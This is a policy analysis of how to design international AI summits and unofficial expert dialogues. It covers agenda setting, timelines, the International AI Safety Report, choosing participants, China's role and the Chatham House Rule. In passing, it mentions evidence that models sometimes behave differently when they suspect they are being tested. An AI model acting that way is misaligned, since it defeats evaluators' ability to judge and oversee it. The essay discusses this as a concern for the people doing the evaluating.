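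The New Delhi summit gives Velasco's side a better answer, because it widened the subject to development and evidently disappointed on development too. Research ICT Africa itself found the summit's governance commitments minimal and "operationally thin". The summit drew pledges of more than $200 billion in investment, but its declaration did little to settle how poorer countries would close their gaps in infrastructure, computing power and funding, and no new coalition of middle powers came out of it.

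Present harms and frontier risks have also become harder to separate since 2023. Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in real cyberattacks, which matter as much to victims in Nairobi as to those in London.

The wider subject may not have caused the fall in safety results after Seoul. The Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit and was already moving American policy away from safety, so a narrow summit might have achieved no more and might have had fewer guests. GovAI gives the wider agenda some credit for bringing in emerging AI powers such as India. A narrow subject suits decisions that a few governments and companies can make on their own, such as whether to test models before release. It is a poor choice for a host whose main aim is to get poorer countries to use and govern AI well. That host would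 do better to state this aim than to add safety as a fifth topic.

### Who sets the agenda

So far the host has made the final decisions on the agenda, with varying amounts of help. Velasco and colleagues compare four arrangements for setting it, which hosts can combine.

| Who sets the agenda | Main advantage | Main drawback | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host | Someone clearly owns the result and can put effort into what it cares about | Topics jump from year to year, and quality depends on the host | AI summits so far |
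| Parallel workstreams, which feed proposals into the main meeting | Specialists keep working on a subject even when the summit's focus moves | Groups lose touch with one another, and coordinating them is expensive | G20; partly in Paris |
| Three successive hosts, who agree on a shared plan | Others can see what is coming and prepare for it | The largest of the three may dominate, and each host has less freedom | Presidencies of the EU Council, over 18 months |
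| An international steering committee | Long-term aims survive a change of host | Members may struggle to agree, and those from outside government may be tokens | Formerly the Global Partnership on AI |

France borrowed from several of these, keeping the final say but sharing the work with a steering committee and several working groups. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a civil society post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends the same for later summits, provided that the working groups have well-defined mandates, clear rules about who can join, and deadlines. The mandate matters most, because a group can finish some tasks, such as mapping a field, without any member having to change what it does. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes the Paris working group they chaired, in which 29 states, six international organisations, seven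 technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months to find points of consensus and map the field of AI governance.

For the AI summits, the memo proposes a committee of core-group governments that would keep a multi-year plan and set the agenda on frontier AI. Three successive hosts would coordinate with one another, and each would choose the topics of its own wider programme. Each host would also keep final authority over its summit's results, so a host that dislikes the plan could follow it on paper and put its effort elsewhere. The contributors had a reason to accept this risk. Governments spend money and prestige on a summit partly because they can shape it, and a host with no freedom might not volunteer.

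It has at least become possible for three hosts to plan together. The United Arab Emirates will follow Switzerland as host in 2028, and the Swiss president said he looked forward to working with the Emirates, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European model would need adapting, though, because three six-month EU presidencies cover only 18 months. Three yearly AI summits span two years or more, so their plan will need revising as the technology changes.

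### Working back from the date

Preparation goes best when the host first chooses the decisions it wants participants to make, then the speakers and sessions that would help them make them. A good candidate is a decision that someone at the meeting has the authority to make but would probably not make alone. "Discuss the risks of frontier AI" is unsuitable because it is not a decision. A better choice is "Each company will publish its safety framework before the next summit", because a chief executive can agree to it and will do so more readily if rivals agree on the same day.

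Before the Seoul summit, *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, by Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues, proposed that the organisers present early findings from the scientific report, ask companies to commit to sharing updated safety policies, and hold discussions on "preparedness gaps", ways in which the world is not ready for the risks of AI. The first two happened in some form. The writers work at GovAI, which was close to the British organisers, so they may have been describing plans already under way.

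A host can also aim for too ambitious a decision. Before the Paris summit, GovAI warned that demanding too much too quickly could drive participants away, and suggested that securing earlier promises might matter more than strengthening them. On this view, the agenda should review progress on old commitments before taking up new ones.

The remaining steps can be scheduled by counting back from the meeting date. The schedule below is for a large government summit and is based on what hosts have done and how much time each step seems to need.

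| Time before the summit | Step | What hosts have done |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months or more | Choose the decisions wanted; announce the date and subject | Switzerland announced the Geneva summit 16 months ahead |
| 9 months | Approach governments that need long notice; commission evidence | Presidents Macron and Xi confirmed China's participation in the Paris summit in May 2024 |
| 7 months | Start working groups with a task and a deadline | The Paris governance group met for seven months |
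| 3 months | Sherpas exchange drafts and list disagreements | Anne Bouverot, of the French summit team, visited officials in Beijing in November 2024 |
| 4 to 6 weeks | Publish the evidence; circulate a nearly final text | The scientific report has come out later than this |
| 1 to 2 weeks | Governments approve the text at home | The EU finished four days before Paris |
| The summit | Settle the remaining disputes; announce results | Britain released its declaration on the first day |

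China's place in the table is based on GovAI's observation that its bureaucracy needs more lead time than most. If a host sends Beijing a draft only two weeks before the meeting, China is unlikely to sign it.

The European Union's approval of the Paris statement shows how little time there is to change a text just before a summit. Officials requested approval on 4 February 2025, six days before the summit, in the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The draft sent to delegations, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still had "XX" in place of the number of participating countries. The vote opened on 5 February, officials extended it twice, and it ended on the evening of 6 February with every delegation in favour, according to the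 Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). Any later change of substance might have sent the text back to 27 governments.

Ministers therefore change little of the main text at the event, and a sensible host doesn't ask them to. The host saves their time for the few points that sherpas could not settle because only a politician can give way. Britain used the time well at Bletchley. The declaration was ready on the first day, and on the second a smaller group of leaders discussed state-led testing of new models, which still needed their authority.

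### The International AI Safety Report

The evidence a host commissions can outlast its summit. A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak proposed an expert panel on the science of frontier AI, which he said was inspired by the UN's climate panel. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the writers were to summarise existing research on frontier AI, make no policy recommendations, and publish before the next summit. Britain would supply the secretariat.

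These terms made the report easier to accept, because a government could back it without endorsing any regulation and nobody had to wait for new experiments. The procedures also allow for disagreement. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice on how the advisory panel works, says the writers should explain where and why experts differ, and can record dissenting views if efforts to reach consensus fail. Climate scientists have a harder task here, because governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line.

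The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. It drew on 75 experts and often gave no confident view, because scientists were still far from a consensus. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), drew on more than 90 experts and came out at the end of January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit.

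Planning for the second edition began almost at once and ran from February to July 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, a team of more than 30 writers then sent early drafts to specialists and a fuller draft to three sets of reviewers: the panel, whose members had been nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations; a group of senior scientists; and companies and civil society groups, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers considered the comments but had full discretion over the content, so no government or company held a veto. The nominating countries include China but not the United States. American officials had commented on drafts, Bengio confirmed, but declined to back the final version.

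The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, 13 days before the New Delhi summit opened, and Bengio presented it there. Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, used his foreword to highlight model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises specific safeguards if its model reaches a certain capability.

It is much harder to establish whether delegates used any of this, and nobody seems to have published a study of it. According to *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a Philippine account, the ministers at Seoul acknowledged the interim version and promised to work together on later ones, but they could have acknowledged it without reading it. The thresholds that Vaishnaw mentioned were already in the Seoul texts.

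The report's publication dates suggest that it had little effect on declarations. When it came out at the end of January 2025, negotiators had been working on the Paris summit for months, and the EU approved the final statement about a week later. Publication 13 days before the New Delhi summit left little more time. Releasing it this close to a summit helps with press coverage and speeches. Governments may have learned of the findings earlier through the panel members they nominated, which is the most likely way for the report to have influenced a negotiation. A host that wants the evidence to shape a text should ask for it two or three months ahead, as an interim version if necessary, and could ask delegations afterwards how they used it.

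Publishing early has a drawback, because the evidence goes out of date quickly. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By the end of 2026, the best models often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The team had already issued two updates between editions, the second (International AI Safety Report, *Second key update*, 2025) in November 2025. Delegates going to Geneva in June 2027 will need much newer evidence than the February 2026 edition contains.

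### Finding topics on which rivals gain by sharing

Scientists have used the International AI Safety Report more visibly than ministers have. In April 2025 Singapore's government brought together researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, to agree on priorities for safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of that meeting, explicitly builds on the report. It sorts the research into three areas: developing trustworthy systems, assessing systems' risks, and controlling systems after deployment through monitoring and intervention.

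A list of priorities is a good place to start an agenda, but rivals will not want to cooperate on every item. The Singapore participants recognised this and looked for areas of mutual interest, where competitors lose little by working together. The usual comparison is with aircraft makers, which compete for orders but exchange information about accidents because a crash frightens passengers away from all of them.

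A little arithmetic shows when sharing pays. Suppose that one developer knows a technique that would make a rival's accidents less likely. Sharing it is worthwhile if

(fall in the chance of the rival's accident) × (harm that accident would do to the sharer) > (advantage the sharer gives up)

If sharing reduces the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 3%, and the developer would lose 200 in such an accident, then sharing is worth 0.02 × 200 = 4 to the developer. It should share the technique if the advantage it gives up is worth 1, and keep the technique to itself if that advantage is worth 10. Because the developer doesn't need anything in return, this kind of sharing is easier to arrange than the precautions in the earlier two-player example, which each side takes only if it trusts the other or fears a penalty.

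The inequality also rules out some topics. An unfair hiring system in one country does almost no harm to a rival country, so the left-hand side is close to zero. The problem may be serious, but rivals have little selfish reason to work on it together, so a host would have to rely on other motives.

Choosing a subject is difficult mostly because countries may give up an advantage by cooperating on it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work in each area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. It concludes that two areas may be suitable: mechanisms for verifying what others are doing with AI, and shared protocols.

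Verification is a good subject for these meetings because a method for checking that a data centre is not training a forbidden model does not improve anyone's models. Both sides also need to trust the method, and each will trust it more if its own engineers helped design it. Shared protocols, such as a common procedure for testing models, can spread good practice without revealing how any particular model works.

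Other topics carry risks that their titles don't show. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may themselves contain knowledge that would help someone build one. In both cases, rivals could still discuss how to run and report the work without sharing the details, so an organiser can often keep such a topic on the agenda by narrowing it.

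The organiser can privately ask each side, a few months ahead, what it would be willing to share and what it would most like to learn. Anything one side is willing to share and the other wants to learn can go on the agenda immediately. The organiser should have people with security expertise check the remaining items before anyone meets, because a participant who realises mid-session that he should not be discussing something will be reluctant to come back.

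## Choosing who takes part

A meeting on frontier AI needs participants who can carry out what they agree to, and they come from a handful of governments and companies. But frontier AI affects almost every country, and governments that had no say in a decision may refuse to support it. Organisers have to decide how far to favour participants who can carry out an agreement over wider representation.

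### Four ways to choose the countries

Velasco and colleagues describe four models, and each tends to fail in its own way.

The host can choose the participants itself, as Britain did when it invited 27 countries and the EU to Bletchley. This is quick and lets the host match the guests to the agenda. But the host doesn't have to explain its choices, so a country left out may suspect favouritism, and a country that came last year can't count on being invited again. The memo suggests that the past, present and next hosts could draw up the list together, which would also give the next host six months to a year to prepare.

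With fixed membership, a country joins by meeting agreed criteria, such as having advanced AI companies or laws on AI. The same governments meet repeatedly and can discuss a subject in more depth, but they may leave out a country they need. The international network of AI safety institutes comes close to this model, and it began without China. *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, an article by Meinhardt and Webster for Stanford's DigiChina project, reports that China then positioned a new body to join.

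A blended model has a permanent core and a changing set of guests. In the G20, for example, the members stay the same and each year's host invites a few more countries. Guests bring other views without slowing down every decision, but the members may have settled everything important before the guests arrive.

The remaining model is to admit every country, as the UN climate talks do. No country can then complain of exclusion, but reaching a decision may be close to impossible. The usual warning is the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, described in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). Governments had prepared for two years and close to 115 leaders came, but a group of major economies and regional representatives negotiated a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord, among themselves. Some developing countries attacked the process as "undemocratic",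 and after a closing session of nearly 13 hours the conference only "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

### What size does to a meeting

If every delegation speaks once for five minutes, the 28 delegations that Britain invited need 2 hours 20 minutes, which leaves time for debate the same day. With 90 delegations, the speeches take 7 hours 30 minutes, a full working day before anyone has replied.

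The number of possible private conversations between pairs of delegations grows even faster. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n delegations, or 378 for 28 delegations and 4,950 for 100. The table also gives the chance that no delegation objects to a text, which is 0.98ⁿ if each independently has a 2% chance of objecting.

| Delegations | Time if each speaks for five minutes | Pairs | Chance that nobody objects |
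|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 120 | 72% |
| 28 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 378 | 57% |
| 90 | 7 hours 30 minutes | 4,005 | 16% |
| 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 4,950 | 13% |

The problem is somewhat smaller than these numbers imply. Pairs can talk at the same time, so 28 delegations could all meet one another in 27 rounds, or 6 hours 45 minutes at 15 minutes a round. A hundred delegations would need 99 rounds and nearly 25 hours, which is still too long for a two-day summit. Allies also tend to object together rather than independently. And the AI summits have not needed unanimity, since a government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it.

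Large conferences also save time by letting countries speak in blocs. At the opening of the Copenhagen conference, seven delegates spoke for groups such as the African countries, the small island states and the EU. The AI summits have few such blocs apart from the EU. A host who expects a hundred delegations could ask regional organisations to agree on speakers a few months ahead.

### Whether larger groups reach weaker agreements

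Many scholars of international cooperation think that large groups agree on less. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, starts from Arild Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program", which holds that when every country must consent, an agreement can include only what the least willing country will accept. Victor proposes involving only the most important countries and giving them strong reasons not to defect. He also recommends greater use of nonbinding texts, reviews and high-level conferences, which is roughly what the AI summits offer.

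Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the supposed trade-off to a single assumption, that all members must adopt the same policy. In the standard example, eleven states share a body of water, and state 1 wants the least pollution while state 11 wants the most. If they vote on one limit for everybody, the majority settles on the limit that state 6 prefers. If only states 1 to 5 are members, they settle on state 3's stricter limit, so a smaller group cooperates more deeply. (The other six states then pollute as they like, and states 1 and 2 could pollute more than they do now without breaking the rule.)

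The result changes when each state can have its own limit, as under the Montreal Protocol. A reluctant state can then join with a modest promise without others having to weaken their own. In Gilligan's model, excluding that state loses its contribution and gains nothing.

The evidence is mixed on whether including more countries limits the depth of cooperation. *Depth, ambition and width in regional economic organizations* (Slapin and Gray, 2014) found no relationship between the number of members and the depth of cooperation. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) studied more than 200 environmental treaties and found that specific obligations discouraged countries from joining, while monitoring and enforcement did not, and offers of assistance encouraged them to join.

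By contrast, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, found that the world trade system did most for its members' trade when it had the fewest members, and that the effect faded until it was no longer statistically significant. They blame consensus decision-making, which lets any member block new rules and for decades let a country that lost a dispute block the ruling. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth appears in first agreements among several states, whose preferences differ most, and expect none in follow-up agreements.

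Large groups seem to weaken agreements most when everyone must accept one text or approve every step, and less when members can promise different things. An AI summit can produce both a shared declaration and commitments that differ between governments or companies. Each reluctant country the host wants to include is likely to weaken the declaration, so a host with a long guest list would do well to keep the declaration short and seek demanding promises only from those willing to make them. This is an inference from treaties on trade and pollution, and AI declarations so far require so little that their depth is hard to measure.

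Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change*, a study of proposals for small "climate clubs", accepts that a few countries meeting in private can bargain faster and posture less, but doubts that this helps much when their interests diverge. The early trade talks succeeded in a small group because every member stood to gain. In climate talks, the major emitters mostly wanted to avoid costs, and the Copenhagen Accord succeeded because its negotiators sidestepped who should cut how much. Leaving out the reluctant countries would make agreement easier but cover fewer emissions.

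Similarly, if Washington and Beijing disagree about whether to slow AI development, they may explain themselves more frankly with nobody else present, but they will still disagree.

Small groups also lose legitimacy, meaning outsiders are less ready to accept their decisions. Falkner distinguishes the legitimacy that comes from a fair and inclusive procedure from the legitimacy that comes from solving the problem, and he thinks no design fully delivers both. As a compromise, the political theorist Robyn Eckersley proposed a climate council of eight to 23 members drawn from "the most capable, the most responsible and the most vulnerable". It would work out deals and then need the approval of the full UN conference. Falkner objects that a council with both the main polluters and their victims would repeat the quarrels of the full conference.

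### China at Bletchley

Britain's 2023 invitation to China to attend its AI summit was especially contentious. At the workshop that Garfinkel and Heim reported on, supporters argued that China would be more willing to adopt rules it had helped to write, and that its AI policy was still flexible but might not stay so. They also expected export controls on chips to delay dangerous Chinese models but not prevent them. Opponents feared that China's presence would make other guests less enthusiastic, cause more disputes, and discourage open discussion of some subjects.

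Inviting China was harder politically, because Britain confirmed the invitation during a row over alleged Chinese spying in Parliament. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, said that the government could not protect the public from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology, as HuffPost UK reported. Liz Truss asked Rishi Sunak, her successor as prime minister, to withdraw the invitation because "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed", according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. Two days before the summit, Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) pointed out that China had accepted but seemed to be leaving room to pull out at the last minute, since the United States had just tightened its controls on chip exports.

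Britain dealt with the problem by using two groups. China joined all the other delegations on the first day and endorsed the declaration. On the second day Sunak announced the agreement on testing new models with what he called "like-minded governments", and Reuters reported that China was neither on the list nor in the talks. The next day China's science ministry said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended the second day's ministerial meeting. He did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, according to The Japan Times (2023), and Britain had declined to explain China's apparent absence. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary from the University of Southampton, argues that his presence there was necessary, given China's influence on how AI develops and spreads.

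China's attendance clearly led to its signing the declaration. Chinese companies later joined the Seoul commitments, and in 2025 leading Chinese AI experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, the counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the association's emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China.

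Much of this might have happened without the invitation. China's government had declared in 2017 that it would take an active part in the global governance of AI, and it published its own governance initiative days before Bletchley. Scholars close to the government were also becoming more interested in catastrophic risks, according to DigiChina. The example of the foreign institutes probably influenced the new association more than Wu's attendance at Bletchley did.

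Truss's prediction has partly come true. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it found compliance patchy elsewhere too. Her objection matters less for the declaration, which contained almost nothing that a government could break. The other harms people feared were small. The United States and the EU came and endorsed the same text as China, and Britain handled the most sensitive business, the testing of new models, in a separate arrangement. On this record, inviting China was a good decision, because it did little harm and gave China a reason to keep coming.

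### From 28 delegations to more than 100

The Seoul summit kept the Bletchley guest list, and again only a smaller group met at leaders' level. France then invited many more countries. Velasco and colleagues expected more than 90 countries in Paris, and the Paris and New Delhi summits each drew participants from more than 100.

As the summits grew, endorsements rose and safety promises became weaker, as Victor would predict. But the summits' subject also widened and the American government changed, so it is unclear how much of this pattern is due to size. The United States endorsed nothing in Paris but endorsed the New Delhi text. Size can't explain that difference, because both meetings were huge.

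New Delhi also shows that organisers can learn little from counting delegations. China's government endorsed the declaration, but few Chinese participants came, perhaps partly because the Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, the second day of the summit. Chinese engineers and scientists therefore missed most of the side meetings, where they might have talked to their foreign counterparts.

Before setting a date, a host can list the ten or fifteen governments, companies and scientists without whom the main decisions would mean little, and check that each can come. The host can also say how senior it expects attendees to be. Some governments have sent heads of state to the AI summits while others have sent junior officials, and Velasco and colleagues think this can cause tension. They note that the G20 makes clear that it expects leaders.

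### Sixteen members for a core group

The core group and wider programme that Velasco and colleagues recommend amount to a blended model. They suggest four criteria for the core group:

- national AI capabilities;
- jurisdiction over organisations that develop state-of-the-art systems;
- a concentration of expert talent;
- existing or developing rules on AI.

They use these to identify 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

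The memo doesn't say how many criteria a country must meet. The second alone would admit only the United States, China, Britain (where Google DeepMind has its headquarters) and perhaps France, the home of Mistral. The fourth would admit dozens of countries. Sixteen countries is a reasonable size for a discussion, but the criteria by themselves don't produce these sixteen.

Under the memo's plan, thirteen of the 28 Bletchley guests would lose their place: Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. The core group would include no country from Africa or Latin America. Kenya would have a particularly good case for inclusion, because it would be the only founding member of the network of AI safety institutes outside the core group. Brazil and Indonesia could ask why the EU gets a seat when five of its member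 states also have their own. Switzerland, which is hosting in 2027, could object that only core members could bid to host.

China is on the list but might still dislike it, because twelve of the sixteen members are the United States, its allies or the EU. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the Chinese delegation at Bletchley called for developing countries to have more representation in AI governance. China could make the same argument against the core group, while also hoping for more friendly votes. The United States might not want a standing group at all, since its officials said in New Delhi that they rejected global governance of AI.

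A decision about testing frontier models is worth little without China and the United States, so their objections are more serious than those of Kenya or Brazil. Kenya or Brazil could not stop the core group from acting, but their objections would make other countries less likely to adopt its rules. Eckersley's idea suggests that the group could address this by adding four seats for the countries that have most to lose from AI and little power over it, with regional organisations choosing who fills them. With 20 members, a round of five-minute speeches would take 1 hour 40 minutes. Falkner's objection applies here too, since more varied members will find it harder to agree, but the four seats are worth adding so that most of the world will consider the group's rules.

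### Companies, civil society, scientists and poorer countries

Governments can't carry out most promises about frontier AI without the companies that build the models. Velasco and colleagues want the leading developers in the core group, perhaps as observers if only countries can be members. They think this would add technical knowledge and make companies more willing to put the results into practice. Excluding companies would emphasize that states are in charge, but the discussion would probably be less well informed.

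A company that takes part has an interest in promises it can keep at no cost. It can get them without open opposition, for example by asking for broader wording or a later deadline. But a developer may accept a strict rule if its rivals must follow it too, so an organiser can negotiate with several developers at once. A rich company may even welcome a strict rule that small competitors can't afford to follow. Governments could ask companies what is technically possible, then decide among themselves what to demand.

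Which companies are missing also matters, because promises from those that take part don't restrain a rival that stays away. AI Frontiers observed that DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, was absent when Chinese companies renewed a set of domestic safety commitments in 2025.

Civil society groups usually attend but seldom affect the agreed text. At Bletchley, some of them joined governments and companies in the first day's discussions, according to the UK government, but the declaration was already finished. France's working groups were a better arrangement because civil society members could comment while officials were still drafting, though that doesn't guarantee influence. A host can go further by sending these groups the draft about three months before the meeting and publishing its reasons for rejecting their main proposals. This makes more work for the drafters, and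 some of the proposals will contradict one another.

Scientists are most useful when a dispute depends on a question of fact. Guest and colleagues expect technical discussions to be easier than political ones because the questions more often have right answers, and people who have worked on them together may find later arguments about policy easier. Historians have found that scientists at the Pugwash conferences could not suspend their national loyalties. The organisers believed they could, and that belief helped to maintain goodwill in bad years. Many of the best-informed AI scientists work for the developers, so a host also needs some who don't.

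Poorer countries need practical help to take part, as well as an invitation. Bletchley had three African delegations, and later summits had many more, but a delegation of two people can't follow five sessions at once or study a draft that arrives the night before. At the Copenhagen climate summit, Bangladesh, Tuvalu, Egypt and Guatemala complained that nobody had contacted them about the consultations that were supposed to settle how to proceed. A host can pay for travel, send drafts early and help countries in a region to share the work. Assistance may also persuade poorer countries to sign, since Bernauer and colleagues found that it had a substantial positive effect on participation in environmental treaties. For AI, that assistance might be computing power or training for officials who have to judge the systems their governments buy.

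### Choosing individuals for expert meetings

At an official meeting the organiser picks the countries, and each government normally picks its own people. At a track 2 dialogue the organiser chooses individuals, and a bad choice can spoil the whole event. Guest and colleagues take their criteria from two handbooks by experienced practitioners, Burgess and Burgess (2010) and Jones (2015). Good participants

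- are well connected to the groups that the dialogue should influence;
- are ready to look beyond official positions and develop new ideas;
- have a reputation for being thoughtful, honest and trustworthy;
- want to solve the problem, and are realistic about how hard it is;
- tend to follow the rules of the meeting;
- get on well with other people.

The handbooks mostly concern violent conflicts, often between groups inside one country, so the criteria may fit AI meetings less well. Following the rules probably matters more there, because a careless participant could give away knowledge that helps a rival build stronger systems.

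The first two criteria, influence and freedom to speak, conflict. An adviser who sees the minister every week has influence but can't easily depart from the official line, while a professor can say anything but may have nobody to pass the discussion on to. Choosing some of each helps, as does including a recently retired official who still knows the people in office. Guest and colleagues add that participants should understand the limits of one another's influence. Otherwise, when a laboratory does the opposite of what its researcher argued for at the dialogue, the others may think the researcher misled them.

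Both sides also need people with different opinions of the other country. If every American at the table favours closer ties with China, critics in Washington can dismiss the result, and the same is true in Beijing.

Guest and colleagues generally favour inviting people from third countries, even to meetings meant to connect Americans and Chinese. Their presence makes the event feel less like a contest between two sides. But it can also give the American side more allies in the room, because among the ten countries that publish the most AI research, only India is neither the United States, nor China, nor a clear American ally. An organiser could instead invite people from neutral countries or from China's partners, but may then get fewer people with the right expertise.

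Shared expertise can matter as much as nationality. Jones gives the example of Indian and Pakistani submariners, who might make progress in a small working group after the main dialogue has stalled, because they trust people who have done the same job. Engineers who test AI models for dangerous capabilities could play a similar role in AI safety meetings.

If the dialogue meets more than once, the organiser also has to decide how many people should come back. Suppose a dialogue of 20 people meets four times and nobody who leaves returns.

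| Replaced at each new meeting | Pairs who have met by the end | Pairs at each later meeting who already know each other (of 190) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 190 | 190 |
| A quarter | 445 | 105 |
| Half | 625 | 45 |

Replacing half the group at each meeting creates more than three times as many acquaintances as keeping everyone, but at every meeting after the first, most people don't know most of the others and half have to learn the rules. Guest and colleagues give no general figure and think the right balance depends on the case. For a dialogue between rivals, where trust is scarce and takes several meetings to build, replacing a quarter or fewer seems sensible. A higher rate suits a series that mainly aims to spread knowledge of the risks. The organiser should also be willing to drop a regular participant, even a well-liked one, who has changed jobs and no longer has anyone to persuade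 in their home country.

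## Running unofficial dialogues between experts from rival countries

Inviting the right experts from rival countries may not be enough to get them to talk frankly. The organiser also has to decide how the conversation runs, who may repeat it afterwards and what the group publishes. The fullest advice for AI dialogues comes from Guest and colleagues. They had little experience of AI safety dialogues, so they drew on histories of earlier meetings, above all the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear weapons, and on the two handbooks that supplied their criteria for choosing participants. One co-author, Fynn Heide, now heads the Safe AI Forum, which organises the best-known dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists.

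### From the opening session to the readout

These dialogues bring 20 or 30 people to a quiet place for two or three days. A facilitator chairs the sessions and helps participants understand one another. Participants have to trust the facilitator before they take risks in front of a rival. It helps if facilitators explain at the start why they took the job, because a motive that emerges later looks as if it was hidden. In one handbook, Jones advises facilitators to be impartial without pretending to be neutral. They may have strong views on AI, and admit to them, as long as they treat both sides fairly.

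Participants use the opening session to agree on shared goals. The facilitator might ask everyone to name an outcome that would be bad for both countries, such as a model that its own developer cannot shut down, and write down the ones nobody disputes. Participants can also agree to set aside disputes they cannot settle, such as those over Taiwan or chip exports. Guest and colleagues admit that setting these aside is a difficult trade-off, because the wider relationship between the two countries also matters.

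Technical sessions come next, since they are the easiest for rivals to hold without taking up national positions. Participants might discuss recent findings on why models disobey instructions, or compare ways of testing models. The agenda also needs separate time for policy, because technical sessions alone would make the meeting a scientific workshop.

Jones describes three kinds of input a facilitator can offer during the discussion. A theoretical input introduces a concept or finding that some people may not know. For instance, if someone argues that good test results are enough to trust a model, the facilitator could mention evidence that models sometimes behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. A content observation interprets what people have just said, which is useful when two of them are talking past each other. A process observation is about how the meeting is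 going.

Jones broke a deadlock with a process observation. He pointed out that each group thought its own side's politics was complex and messy and the other side's was orderly, so each was waiting for the other to make the first move. The same misunderstanding could easily arise in a dialogue on AI. Americans know how much their agencies and companies disagree, but may imagine that Beijing follows a single plan, and Chinese participants may imagine the same of Washington and Silicon Valley.

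If the participants are still stuck, the organiser can hand the question to a working group. A smaller group gives each person more time to speak. In a 90-minute session, 20 participants have four and a half minutes each, while five have 18. The organiser can also choose members who know the subject and get on with one another. The other participants may not accept a result they had no part in, so the group should report back while they can still change it.

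Meals and excursions give experts more chances to talk informally, as Pugwash's busy social programme did for its scientists. Jones therefore recommends a comfortable venue where people can eat and go out together, in a place with good flight connections and visas that everyone can get. Visa problems kept some scientists away from Pugwash. He also advises meeting on neutral ground, so that neither side feels the other is hosting. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore and Switzerland, which both have fairly good relations with the United States and China.

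Most AI experts speak English, but selecting only fluent speakers excludes some good people. Interpreters make it possible to include them, but waiting for each speaker to finish before translating halves the time available for discussion. Simultaneous interpreting avoids the delay, but it requires interpreters who know machine learning well enough to keep up.

Some words cause misunderstandings even between fluent speakers. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking AI researchers treat as separate fields. The title of a 2025 Chinese industry text uses the word once, and the official English version translates it as "Security and Safety". Experts can prepare a glossary of such terms before a dialogue, and preparing it together may itself be useful cooperation. American and Chinese nuclear specialists compiled one, which seems to have helped them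 work together.

In the last session, participants decide what to publish. A readout can list the group's shared worries, the measures it recommends, and the unresolved questions it wants researched further. Guest and colleagues expect most of a dialogue's influence to come from what participants later tell their own institutions in private. An organiser who agrees should use part of this session to ask each participant whom they will talk to at home, and about what.

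### Confidentiality and names

Most dialogues of this kind use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or which organisation that person belongs to. The rule also forbids them to reveal who else attended, so an organiser who wants to publish a list of names needs everyone's consent.

The Chatham House Rule lets people say things their employers would not, and change their minds without embarrassment. It can also help a good proposal get a fair hearing, since people in Washington may reject an idea merely because a Chinese scientist had it first. But participants can break the rule by accident. If only one person in the room works for a certain company, "someone from that company told us" identifies the speaker. The rule also has no legal force, so it depends on participants wanting to be invited to the next meeting.

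Confidentiality makes it harder to hold participants to account. A company researcher can support strict limits in a meeting while the company lobbies against them, and outsiders won't know to object. Outsiders also cannot tell whose interests shaped the final text. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering invited journalists partly to avoid appearing secretive. Guest and colleagues think the benefits of confidentiality outweigh its drawbacks in meetings of private experts, but that it may do more harm than good in meetings between governments.

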